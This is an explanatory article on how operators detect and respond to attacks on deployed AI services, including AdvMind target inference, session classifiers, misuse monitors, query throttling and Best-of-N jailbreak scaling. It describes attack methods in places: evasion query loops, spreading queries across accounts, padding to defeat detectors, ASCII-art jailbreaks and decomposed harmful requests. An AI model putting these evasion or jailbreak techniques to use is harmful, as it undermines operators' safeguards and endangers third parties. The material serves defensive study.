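# Responding to attacks on deployed AI systems once the attacker's goal is known

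## What an attack on a deployed AI system is, and what a response can achieve

An attack on a deployed AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a model already in service behave in a way its operator did not intend, or to take from it something the operator meant to keep. The operator is whoever runs the service, such as a bank that checks customers' faces, an email provider that filters spam, or a company that sells access to a language model (a model that reads and writes text, like those behind chatbots). An operator who notices an attack in progress can slow the attacker down, refuse the queries, close accounts, send back misleading answers, repair the system, or pursue the people responsible. Which of these responses makes sense depends largely on the attacker's goal.

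An outsider normally has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but cannot see its weights, the numbers set during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker needs only the interface that the service offers to every customer. This also gives the operator a chance to respond, because the attacker's queries pass through a service that the operator runs and can log.

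### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, gives a wrong answer. Cruder versions are common in practice. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that US state workforce agencies used. People wore masks, or submitted deepfakes or pictures of other people, to claim unemployment benefits.

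Researchers mostly study subtler changes. In a targeted attack on a classifier *f*, the attacker starts with a picture *x* and chooses the class *c\** that *f* should return. The attacker then looks for an altered picture *x\** such that *f*(*x\**) = *c\** and no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount ε. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class and is easier. With black-box access, the attacker sends many slightly different copies of the picture, uses the answers to work out which changes raise the score of *c\**, alters the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

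In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case involving Proofpoint, an email security company. Researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint was attaching its model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the results, and used the copy to design messages that the real filter would miss. Adversarial distillation is model extraction from a language model, in which someone trains another model on its outputs without permission. For instance, a rival firm might ask a commercial chatbot many programming questions and train its own model on the answers. AI companies reported campaigns like this in 2025 and 2026.

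A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it is meant to refuse. In one published example, the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the same request with the word typed normally supplies the harmful information.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, a file or an email, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward the user's private mail to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types the overriding instructions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the literature on attacks against language models, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive from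 outside sources. This narrower definition is more useful to an operator because it separates prompt injections from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection, and suspending their account would then punish the wrong person.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make the trained model misbehave. It threatens deployed systems that keep learning from what users submit. Attackers once fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

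The harm an attack can do depends on what the operator has connected to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot without tools from an agent, which is a model that can act through other software. A jailbreak of the chatbot produces objectionable text, while the same jailbreak of an agent can become a command to send, write or execute something.

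### Detection, goal and attribution

A defender may know that an attack is happening (detection), what it is for (the attacker's goal), and which person or organisation is behind it (attribution). Some of these are much harder to find out than others.

Detecting an attack can be close to impossible from a single input but fairly easy from a series of them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that recognising a single doctored input is as hard as building a classifier that nobody can fool. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who developed *AdvMind* to infer which class an attacker is aiming at, observe that a black-box evasion attack produces many similar but non-identical queries, which an operator can spot by comparing each query with earlier ones. This comparison is called stateful detection.

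The attacker's goal is harder to identify, especially early in an attack. Security textbooks sort attacks by whether they threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but these categories are too broad to identify the goal. An operator who knows that an attack threatens the integrity of a face recognition system knows that the attacker wants a wrong answer, but not whose face the attack concerns.

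Attribution is harder still, because an account name doesn't show who is using the account, and one party can run many accounts that appear to belong to different users (Sybil accounts). Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks have long had the same problem. Observers widely blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang as the culprit.

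A company's model might answer questions about pictures and also confirm identities from portraits. If one account sends it several hundred almost identical portraits within an hour, how the company should respond depends on what the sender is trying to achieve.

Suppose an attacker is making a picture meant to make the model mistake a stranger for a particular employee. The damage comes later, when somebody uses the finished picture to log in. The operator can warn that employee and require a second proof of identity only for logins under that name, but it must first know which employee the attacker is targeting.

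Now suppose the sender is building a copy of the model. No single answer does much harm, but many answers together do. The operator can limit the harm by giving fewer or less detailed answers, and can keep records that might later show where the copy came from, but warning an employee would not help.

The portraits may instead carry tiny alterations meant to stop the model from refusing, so that it explains how to make a weapon. One complete answer is enough to cause the full harm, so a monthly cap on queries helps very little. The operator has to block that answer, find out whether an earlier variant of the attack already succeeded, and fix the vulnerability before other people learn how to exploit it.

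An attacker can also pursue one goal to reach another. The Silent Break Security researchers extracted a model to evade it, and Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. An operator who correctly recognises that a model is being copied may therefore still be wrong about what the attacker wants the copy for.

### Denial, punishment and remediation

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2016), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe that it will cost them more than it brings in. His subject is conflict between states, and the fit with a company and its customers is loose, but two of his mechanisms carry over well. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or too expensive to bother with. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by the prospect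 of a penalty afterwards. (His other two, economic interdependence and international norms, are mostly beyond the reach of a single operator.)

In practice, denial and punishment differ in how much they depend on attribution. Denial is "indifferent to attribution," in Nye's words, so a query limit slows an attacker even if nobody knows who they are. Punishment usually requires a known target, and The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* adds that its effect is slower and blunter when the attacker is hard to identify. The defender doesn't have to be certain, though. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, and the attacker can never be sure how much the defender has worked out. He also mentions that a victim can penalize an anonymous attacker by publishing the attacker's code, which lets everyone patch against it and makes an expensive tool worthless. An operator that shares a newly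 discovered jailbreak with other companies does something similar.

Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the attacker believes. A secret defence may stop an attack, but it cannot deter attackers until they have run into it or heard of it.

Remediation, by contrast, is meant to repair the weakness an attack used and undo the harm it did. Eykholt and colleagues say the usual steps in computer security are cutting malicious connections, writing new detection rules, and quarantining malicious files. When Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, Microsoft's remedy was to take it offline.

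Most responses serve one aim chiefly and another in passing, and they differ in what the operator has to know before using them.

| Response | Aim | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting queries | Denial | Very little; a limit can apply to everyone |
| Rejecting queries | Denial | Which queries belong to the attack |
| Suspending accounts | Denial, with a mild element of punishment | Which accounts take part |
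| Returning altered answers | Denial | Which queries to alter, and ideally the goal they serve |
| Repairing the system | Remediation, and denial of the next attempt | Which weakness the attacker used and what harm followed |
| Proving that a model is a copy | Groundwork for punishment | Which model to examine |
| Naming, suing or sanctioning | Punishment | Who is behind the attack |

### Four measures of a response

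The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attacker reaches the goal. A low rate can mislead when attempts are easy to repeat. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

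So it also matters how many queries and accounts, and how much time and money, an attacker needs. Money alone may be a weak obstacle. Pang and colleagues report that in 2020 one commercial image-checking service gave the first 2,500 queries free and then charged $2.40 per thousand. At those prices, an evasion attack of 1,000 queries would have been free, and a million queries towards copying the model would have cost about $2,400.

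The harm to honest users includes higher prices, worse answers and false positives, which are honest users or queries that a system treats as an attack. Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* that a false alarm may set off a damaging reaction, such as deleting important data, and that a stream of false alarms can wear a system down.

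The fourth measure is how long the effect lasts once attackers adapt. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Defences have a poor record against such attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that bypassed ten methods of detecting doctored inputs in one study and defeated thirteen published defences in another.

A small simulation by Eykholt and colleagues bears on all four. They ran a black-box evasion attack 100 times against an image classifier already hardened by training on doctored pictures. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded every time, after about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that compares each query with the last 50 and raises an alarm when two are too alike, and the attack succeeded only 13 times. Next they had the attacker send random harmless pictures between the rounds of the attack. With 35 harmless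 rounds in each gap, the attack succeeded 23 times, and a successful attack took about 110 rounds on average, up from about three. Eykholt and colleagues also state that with longer gaps the attack almost always succeeds. That is plausible for a detector that keeps only the last 50 queries, but their table of results stops at 35 rounds.

To estimate the harm to honest users, they ran the detector on three standard test collections, containing 10,000 small photographs, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 pictures of landmarks. It raised no false alarms. This is encouraging but probably understates the false alarm rate in real use, because items in a test collection are separate recordings or photographs, while a real customer may upload the same photo four times with different cropping.

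### Why a defence need not be perfect

Eykholt and colleagues argue that hardly any real service matches the setup in much evasion research, which tests a model in isolation, lets the attacker query it without limit, and gives the defender one chance to build something unbreakable. A website's passwords don't need to survive unlimited guessing, because the site locks an account after a few failures and raises an alert. The operator of an AI service can likewise watch the query log and tighten limits when something looks wrong. A detector that only delays the attacker is still useful, because it gives the operator time to take other measures.

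Partial defences can also add up. Three layers that each stop half of all attacks would together let through one in eight if they failed independently, but often they don't. Vassilev and colleagues caution that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. But many real attackers are not very sophisticated. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords), researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, all made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than the mathematical methods of the research literature.

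The argument is weaker for some goals than for others. An attacker who has trained a copy of the model can prepare the attack offline, where the operator can't see it, and Eykholt and colleagues concede that their monitoring only slows attackers who are actively probing the service. An attacker with a ready-made jailbreak doesn't need to probe either. When a single success does all the damage, as with weapon instructions or an agent that transfers money, a response may come too late. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing such systems on the assumption that the model will at some point do what the attacker wants, and limiting what it can reach. For example, an email assistant without permission to forward messages will not forward them, even if an email it reads contains instructions to do so.

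## Estimating the attacker's goal from the queries

An operator who has noticed an attack still has to work out what the attacker wants. In an evasion attack on an image classifier, the operator can infer the target class from the queries, because the attacker changes the image step by step to move it towards that class. Pang and colleagues designed AdvMind to reconstruct those steps. Attacks on language models don't leave such a sequence, so operators look at an account's behaviour, its requests and what it has already obtained.

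### How AdvMind works

AdvMind deals with targeted evasion attacks from a single account on a service that returns a score for every class. In each round of the attack, the attacker sends perhaps 100 copies of the current picture, each with slightly different random noise, then moves the picture a small step towards the target class.

AdvMind first groups the queries into batches, one for each round. The batches form separate clusters because the noise is small compared with the attacker's steps. In the tests that Pang and colleagues ran, each step was ten times as large as the noise. An attacker could blur the clusters by making the noise as large as the steps, but they calculate that this would raise the upper bound on the attack's error about tenfold. (The bound describes the worst case, so the real cost of blurring may be smaller.)

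AdvMind then estimates the picture at the centre of each batch. An attacker can interfere with this by mixing in fake queries, which pull a simple average away from the true centre. To limit their pull, AdvMind starts from the median of the batch and corrects it. For each pixel, the estimate is

*x̃* = *m* + (*s* / 0.4132) × the average of ψ((*xᵢ* − *m*) / *s*), where ψ(*z*) = (*eᶻ* − 1) / (*eᶻ* + 1).

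Here *xᵢ* is the pixel's value in query *i*, *m* is the median of those values, *s* is their median distance from *m*, and 0.4132 is a constant that suits bell-shaped noise. The function ψ stays between −1 and 1, so a query extremely far from the others has hardly more influence than one moderately far away.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 in seven real queries, and 200 in three fake ones. The true centre is 100. The average of all ten values is 130, while AdvMind's formula gives about 102.5. The median alone is slightly closer here, at 101.5, but Pang and colleagues prefer the corrected estimate because the median does not use the points at the edges of the batch.

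Subtracting one centre from the next gives the direction *d* in which the attacker moved. The operator owns the model, so it can calculate the gradient for each class exactly, whereas the attacker has to estimate it from answers. Let *g_c* be the direction in which the score of class *c* rises fastest. AdvMind compares the two directions by their cosine similarity:

score(*c*) = (*d* · *g_c*) / (‖*d*‖ ‖*g_c*‖)

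The result is 1 if the attacker moved directly towards class *c*, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and −1 if the attacker moved directly away from it. AdvMind turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. It then multiplies each class's probabilities across steps and picks the class with the largest product. In the tests, it had to reach a confidence of 0.6 before naming a target.

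### A worked example

In a simplified example, a face recognition system takes pictures with only two pixels and recognizes three employees, Alice, Bob and Carol. Brightening the first pixel moves the model's output toward Alice, darkening it moves the output toward Carol, and brightening the second pixel moves the output toward Bob. An attacker sends three batches of queries, so there are two steps from one batch to the next. Both steps brighten both pixels, the first more than the second.

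| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, first step | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Probability from the first step | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity, second step | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.92 |
| Probability from the second step | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Product rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Neither step reaches the threshold of 0.6 by itself, but together they do, and AdvMind outputs Alice as its estimate. Cosine similarities run from −1 to 1, so one step can favour one class over another by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4. AdvMind therefore usually needs several steps.

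Multiplying the probabilities treats each step as independent evidence. This is a simplification, because an attacker who misjudges the direction in one round may well make the same mistake in the next.

### Altering the answers to expose the target

Watching passively can take many rounds. The attacker's estimates are noisy, so the path wanders, and two classes may have such similar gradients that a step towards one looks like a step towards the other. AdvMind therefore alters its answers so that the attacker's next queries reveal more. For a query *xᵢ* near the centre *x̃*, the service returns

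*f̂*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*x̃*) + *G* · (*xᵢ* − *x̃*), with *G* = (1 − μ) *g*(*x̃*) + μ*M*.

The first part, *f*(*x̃*), is the model's true answer at the centre. The second part makes the scores change linearly as the picture moves away from the centre, and *G* contains the direction of that change for each class. *G* mixes the true gradients, *g*(*x̃*), with an artificial pattern *M*, in which the directions for different classes are perpendicular. The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets *M*'s share of the mixture.

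With three classes, for example, *M* could make Alice's score rise with pixels 1, 4, 7 and so on, Bob's with pixels 2, 5, 8 and Carol's with pixels 3, 6, 9. An attacker who follows Alice's score then brightens Alice's pixels in addition to following the true gradient, and the operator can recognise this. To subtract the pattern, the attacker would have to know which one the operator picked, and a picture with many pixels has too many possible patterns to try them all.

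A larger μ makes the target easier to recognise and misleads the attacker more, so fewer attacks succeed. But an attacker who notices that the answers have become useless may stop relying on them, and the queries then reveal nothing about the target. Pang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping μ small, and used 0.1 for ordinary photographs and 0.3 for medical images and faces.

They also argue that honest users would hardly notice. The altered answer stays close to the true one as long as the query is close to the centre, and they prove a limit on the difference. But they didn't measure how the alterations affect honest users' results.

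### What the tests found

Pang and colleagues tested AdvMind in a game against an attacker. The attacker picked a random picture and a random target class, and won by producing a picture that the model assigned to that class. AdvMind won by naming the target class first. The pictures came from four collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes; skin lesions in seven disease classes; and the faces of 50 people. They ran two attack methods on all four collections and a third, which needs more computation, only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

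The basic version, which uses a simple average and does not alter the answers, won about half the games within ten rounds on the small photographs and about 90 per cent on the skin lesions and faces. Fake queries reduced its success, especially on the larger pictures. The full version, which uses the robust estimate and alters the answers, identified the right target about 75 per cent of the time by the third round in most settings, even when half the queries were fake. The paper's headline claim is slightly stronger, at over 75 per cent on average after fewer than three batches.

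The attacker won almost no games against the full version, but the games lasted only ten rounds and, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, most attacks don't succeed that early. They also claim that AdvMind increases the number of queries adaptive attacks need by over 60 per cent, but none of their reported experiments shows how they arrived at this figure.

On CIFAR-10, with 100 queries per round, AdvMind's success rate fell to about 10 per cent once 60 per cent or more of the queries were fake. A drop around this point makes sense, because the median can take any value once most queries are fake. The attack's success rate fell to about zero at the same point, because too few real queries remained to estimate the gradient.

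Pang and colleagues say the attacker must choose between hiding the target and reaching it cheaply. An attacker with enough money might still hide the target and reach it. When 60 per cent of the queries are fake, the attacker pays for 2.5 queries to get each useful one, which is only a few dollars at the prices mentioned earlier. In a separate test with half the queries fake, raising the number per round from 20 to 200 increased the attack's success rate from about 10 to 40 per cent, but AdvMind's success rate also rose, from about 70 to 100 per cent. Pang and colleagues did not test large numbers of queries with more than half fake, which a patient attacker would probably try.

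AdvMind also assumes one attacker with one account, so several accounts working together could split the sequence of queries between them. Like other kinds of monitoring, it can't help against an attacker who works offline on a copy of the model. An untargeted attack has no target class for AdvMind to find. Pang and colleagues identify the target but leave the choice of countermeasure to later work.

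### Recognising the type of attack on a language model

People use language models for an almost unlimited range of purposes, so an operator can't calculate a gradient for each possible goal. The operator can instead sort attacks into broad types. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) trains a detector to classify a session, meaning one user's visit, as benign or as one of eight types of attack. It judges whole sessions because a single request is weak evidence of the user's goal. A request that triggers a safety filter might be a researcher's curiosity, a typing error or the start of a jailbreak.

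All of Lee's data come from a program that simulates users and attack campaigns, because no public collection of labelled attacks on language-model services exists. Companies have reasons not to release one, since it would reveal which attacks got through and show attackers what detectors look for. A simulated distillation campaign averages about 12 accounts. They behave like casual users at first, then probe the model, and then work through one subject after another for about a month. The detector, a large set of decision trees, uses features such as the number of requests, the time between them, the range of subjects and whether accounts share internet addresses.

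Lee measures performance on the first task, separating hostile from benign sessions, by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile sessions that the detector flags. Flagging more sessions raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of sessions that are hostile, which was 0.03 in Lee's test.

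The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which are available only in a simulation. The same detector scored 0.313 when Lee graded it against the kind of labels a company's safety team would have, which are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. In the simulation, for instance, only 10 per cent of distillation sessions ever receive a label, typically after about 90 days.

Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels used to grade it. That is correct inside the simulation, where Lee knows who the attackers are. A company that measured 0.313 on its real traffic couldn't tell whether the errors were in its detector or its labels.

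Identifying the type of attack was much harder. Lee measures this with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is low if either is low, so a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all nine classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign use.

When the detector chose the most probable class, macro-F1 was 0.295, although 98 per cent of its answers were right. Nearly all sessions are benign, so "benign" was almost always the most probable answer, even for sessions that looked suspicious. Lee then changed the rule so that the detector accepts "benign" only if its probability is at least 0.95. Otherwise, it chooses the attack type whose probability exceeds the threshold set for that type by the largest factor.

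Suppose a session has a 0.90 probability of being benign, 0.06 of being distillation and 0.04 of belonging to a bot farm, and the thresholds are 0.02 for distillation and 0.03 for bot farms. The old rule would label the session benign, but the new one labels it distillation, because 0.06 is three times the distillation threshold while 0.04 is only a third above the bot-farm threshold. The new rule raised macro-F1 to 0.489.

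| Type of attack | What the attacker does | F1, most probable class | F1, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Gets around the model's refusals | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Distillation | Copies the model's abilities | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Denial of service | Floods the service with requests | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Harmful use | Seeks help with extortion or malware | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Bot farm | Runs a fleet of fake accounts | 0.48 | 0.38 |
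| Credential abuse | Uses stolen access keys | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Data extraction | Extracts training data or hidden instructions | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Agentic misuse | Uses the model's tools to attack others | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The new rule was much better than the old one at recognising jailbreaks and distillation, but slightly worse on three types that the old rule already recognised fairly well. Agentic misuse remained almost impossible to identify. An operator with this detector would often know that a session is hostile but not which response fits.

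Real traffic would probably be harder still. Lee programmed the simulated distillers to cover subjects systematically, and the range of subjects became one of the features the detector relied on most. Lee leaves open how much of the detector's success comes from this circularity. Each simulated attacker also never changes role, and the detector isn't designed to recognise campaigns that combine several goals.

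### Goals spread over several conversations

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses this case to illustrate decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless.

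An operator can look beyond the latest question for signs of a user's underlying goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists the model's first response, the rest of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. Using more of these sources costs more and intrudes further on people's privacy.

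The simplest option is to have a language model read the whole conversation. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an analyser that does this several times, explains its reasoning each time and takes a majority vote. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, the analyser rereads the conversation along with the competing explanations. Reading the whole conversation can catch a user who reveals a harmful purpose gradually, but a user can avoid detection by opening a new conversation for each question.

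Brown and colleagues therefore pool evidence by user. Their method scores every prompt for suspicion, keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hostile case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for filtering. Attackers could still cause many more false positives by padding their accounts with harmless questions.

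Another approach is to track what a user has obtained and ignore the reasons they give. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that stated intent is easy to fake, since anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. Its detector reads only the model's outputs and checks them against an expert-written list of components for each kind of attack. A phishing kit, for example, might need a login form, code that sends email and a message template. Each component a user obtains stays on their record permanently, and the detector flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

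In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75 per cent of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent. Magnet also withstood repetition fairly well. When Isak and Dressman flooded an account's history with copies of one hostile session, the share of attacks that Magnet caught fell from 73 to 66 per cent. For a rival detector that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages, the share fell from 59 to 43 per cent.

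The permanent record is also a weakness, because honest customers come closer to being flagged the longer they use the service. A web developer, for example, may have legitimate reasons to ask for a login form in March, email code in June and a message template in September. Magnet can also recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested it on only two, phishing and firebombs. They assumed that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector.

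*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the operator can tell users apart. The system compares each new request with earlier ones from all users. It uses two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a point in space. Sun and colleagues trained the first to place fragments of the same hidden goal close together, even if they look unrelated, such as questions about wiring and about fertilizer. The second measures ordinary similarity and helps avoid flagging honest users who ask about related topics.

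On constructed data with about 8,600 malicious goals, TwinGate recognised more than 76 per cent of the goals it had not seen in training, with a false positive rate below 0.2 per cent. At that rate, a million honest requests could still produce up to 2,000 false alarms. Without reliable accounts, an operator can refuse a suspicious request but doesn't know whom to suspend.

Defenders also need to recognise the goal before the attacker reaches it, because after that, recognising it only helps with the cleanup. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. A monitor is a second system that follows what the agent does and flags suspected misuse. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated decomposition attacks from honest use well, with an AUC of 0.95. But when Pramod and colleagues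 counted only flags raised between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal, every monitor did poorly on these attacks.

They also found that monitors detected prompt injections far better when they judged the agent's actions (AUC 0.99) than when they judged the content of the conversation (AUC 0.52, barely better than guessing). In a prompt injection the user's request is innocent, so looking for a malicious user is the wrong approach.

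### How often a flag is right

Most users are honest, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 2 per cent of sessions are hostile and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them while flagging 1 per cent of honest sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, 200 are hostile, and the detector flags 190 of those. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest ones. The probability that a flagged session is hostile is therefore 190 / (190 + 98), or about 0.66. About a third of the flagged sessions are honest, even though the detector classifies about 99 per cent of all sessions correctly.

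The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 0.2 per cent of sessions were hostile, only 16 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Lee's detector caught 99.3 per cent of hostile sessions with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but only 77 per cent of its flags were correct because just 3.2 per cent of sessions were hostile.

This makes many published results look better than they would be in practice. Isak and Dressman tested on a balanced set of scenarios. If that means half were hostile, their figures imply that about 95 per cent of Magnet's flags were right, but with 2 per cent hostile users only about 30 per cent would be. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it changes with the share of attacks in the test. They instead report how many attacks a monitor catches when it may flag up to 10 per cent of honest transcripts. That limit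 still allows many false alarms. If 2 per cent of transcripts were hostile, only about 17 per cent of the flags from a monitor at that limit would be right, even if it caught every attack.

The probability that the operator has identified the right goal is lower still. If the detector in the illustration identifies the correct goal for 70 per cent of the hostile sessions it flags, then only about 46 per cent of all flagged sessions are both hostile and matched to the correct goal. That might justify slowing the user down, but hardly closing the account.

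More evidence can help if it adds new information. If a second flag on the same user were independent of the first, the probability that the user is hostile would rise from 0.66 to more than 0.99. But a security researcher whose questions about malware trigger one false alarm will probably trigger another for the same reason.

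## Limiting the number of queries and raising their cost

An operator who isn't sure that a user is hostile can throttle the account, limiting how many queries it may send in a given time, instead of closing it. The limit can apply to everyone or only to accounts that a detector has flagged. An honest user who hits the limit has to wait but keeps the service, so a false positive does less harm than it would with a suspension.

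### How long throttling delays an attack

An attacker who needs *Q* queries and has *k* accounts, each limited to *r* queries an hour, needs at least *Q* / (*r* × *k*) hours.

In AdvMind's standard test, the attacker sends 10 rounds of 100 queries, or 1,000 in total. If each account is limited to 20 queries an hour, this takes 50 hours with one account but 2.5 hours with 20. The attacker can easily split a round between accounts because its 100 queries don't depend on each other's answers. Each of the 20 accounts sends five queries, and the attacker combines the answers before starting the next round. A real attack would often need more rounds and take longer.

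Copying a model usually takes more queries, so a limit delays it more. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested several ways of copying small image classifiers. MixMatch, which works only if the attacker already has suitable pictures, used 8,000 queries. DataFree, which makes do with artificial pictures, used at least 2 million. At 20 queries an hour, the attacks would take this long:

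| Attack | Queries | One account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen attempts at a jailbreak | 15 | 45 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Evasion attack in AdvMind's standard test | 1,000 | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Copying a classifier with MixMatch | 8,000 | 17 days | 20 hours |
| Copying a classifier with DataFree | 2 million | 11 years | 7 months |

The delay helps only if the operator responds before it ends. Two days is normally enough time for someone to look at an alert and warn the employee whose face the attacker is imitating, but two hours in the middle of the night may not be.

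Ordinary prices add little protection. Pang and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, which are free, so an attacker with 20 new accounts would get 50,000 free queries. To make an evasion attack of 1,000 queries cost $1,000, the operator would have to charge $1 per query. A customer who checks 100,000 pictures a month would then pay $100,000 instead of about $234.

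Attackers with many accounts can also stay below any limit that honest users would accept. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of the company's Claude language models. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted a month, the average account sent about 22 messages a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more.

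The number of exchanges per account varied widely. One campaign made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or more than 3,400 per account, so a limit might have slowed it down. But the attacker could have opened more accounts. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges would take 160,000 accounts. How much that would deter an attacker depends on how hard it is to open an account.

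Anthropic's account, including these figures, does not show how well query limits worked. Lee considers rate limits well tested and argues that the tools card networks use, which keep fraud at about 7 cents per $100 of payments, largely carry over to AI services. This is an analogy rather than field data, and it misses an important difference: cardholders notice and report false charges, but nobody outside the operator is likely to notice that an account is copying a model. Neither Anthropic nor Lee reports how many real attacks a query limit has stopped or delayed.

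### What a cap on attempts achieves

The number of jailbreak attempts matters more than the time they take. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some forbidden requests are much more likely to succeed than others.

Suppose half of all forbidden requests have a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer on each attempt, and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is about 5 per cent, from which the formula predicts that 99 per cent of requests will succeed within 100 attempts. The true figure is about 55 per cent, because nearly all the easy requests succeed but only about 10 per cent of the hard ones do. The share of requests that succeed therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the first few attempts an operator allows are the most valuable to the attacker.

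Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured this with 159 forbidden requests, counting a request as a success if any attempt at it worked. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) after *N* attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the kind of input. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, the success rate was 41 per cent after 100 attempts and 78 per cent after 10,000. These results imply that *a* is about 3.2 and *b* about 0.28 (with natural logarithms). With those values, the success rate after ten attempts would be about 18 per cent, so a cap of ten would have cut it by more than half compared with a cap of 100. But an attacker with 20 accounts would get 200 attempts under the same cap, for a predicted success rate of about 48 per cent. The attack was also cheap. Hughes and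 colleagues spent only $9 to reach a 50 per cent success rate on GPT-4o with 100 attempts.

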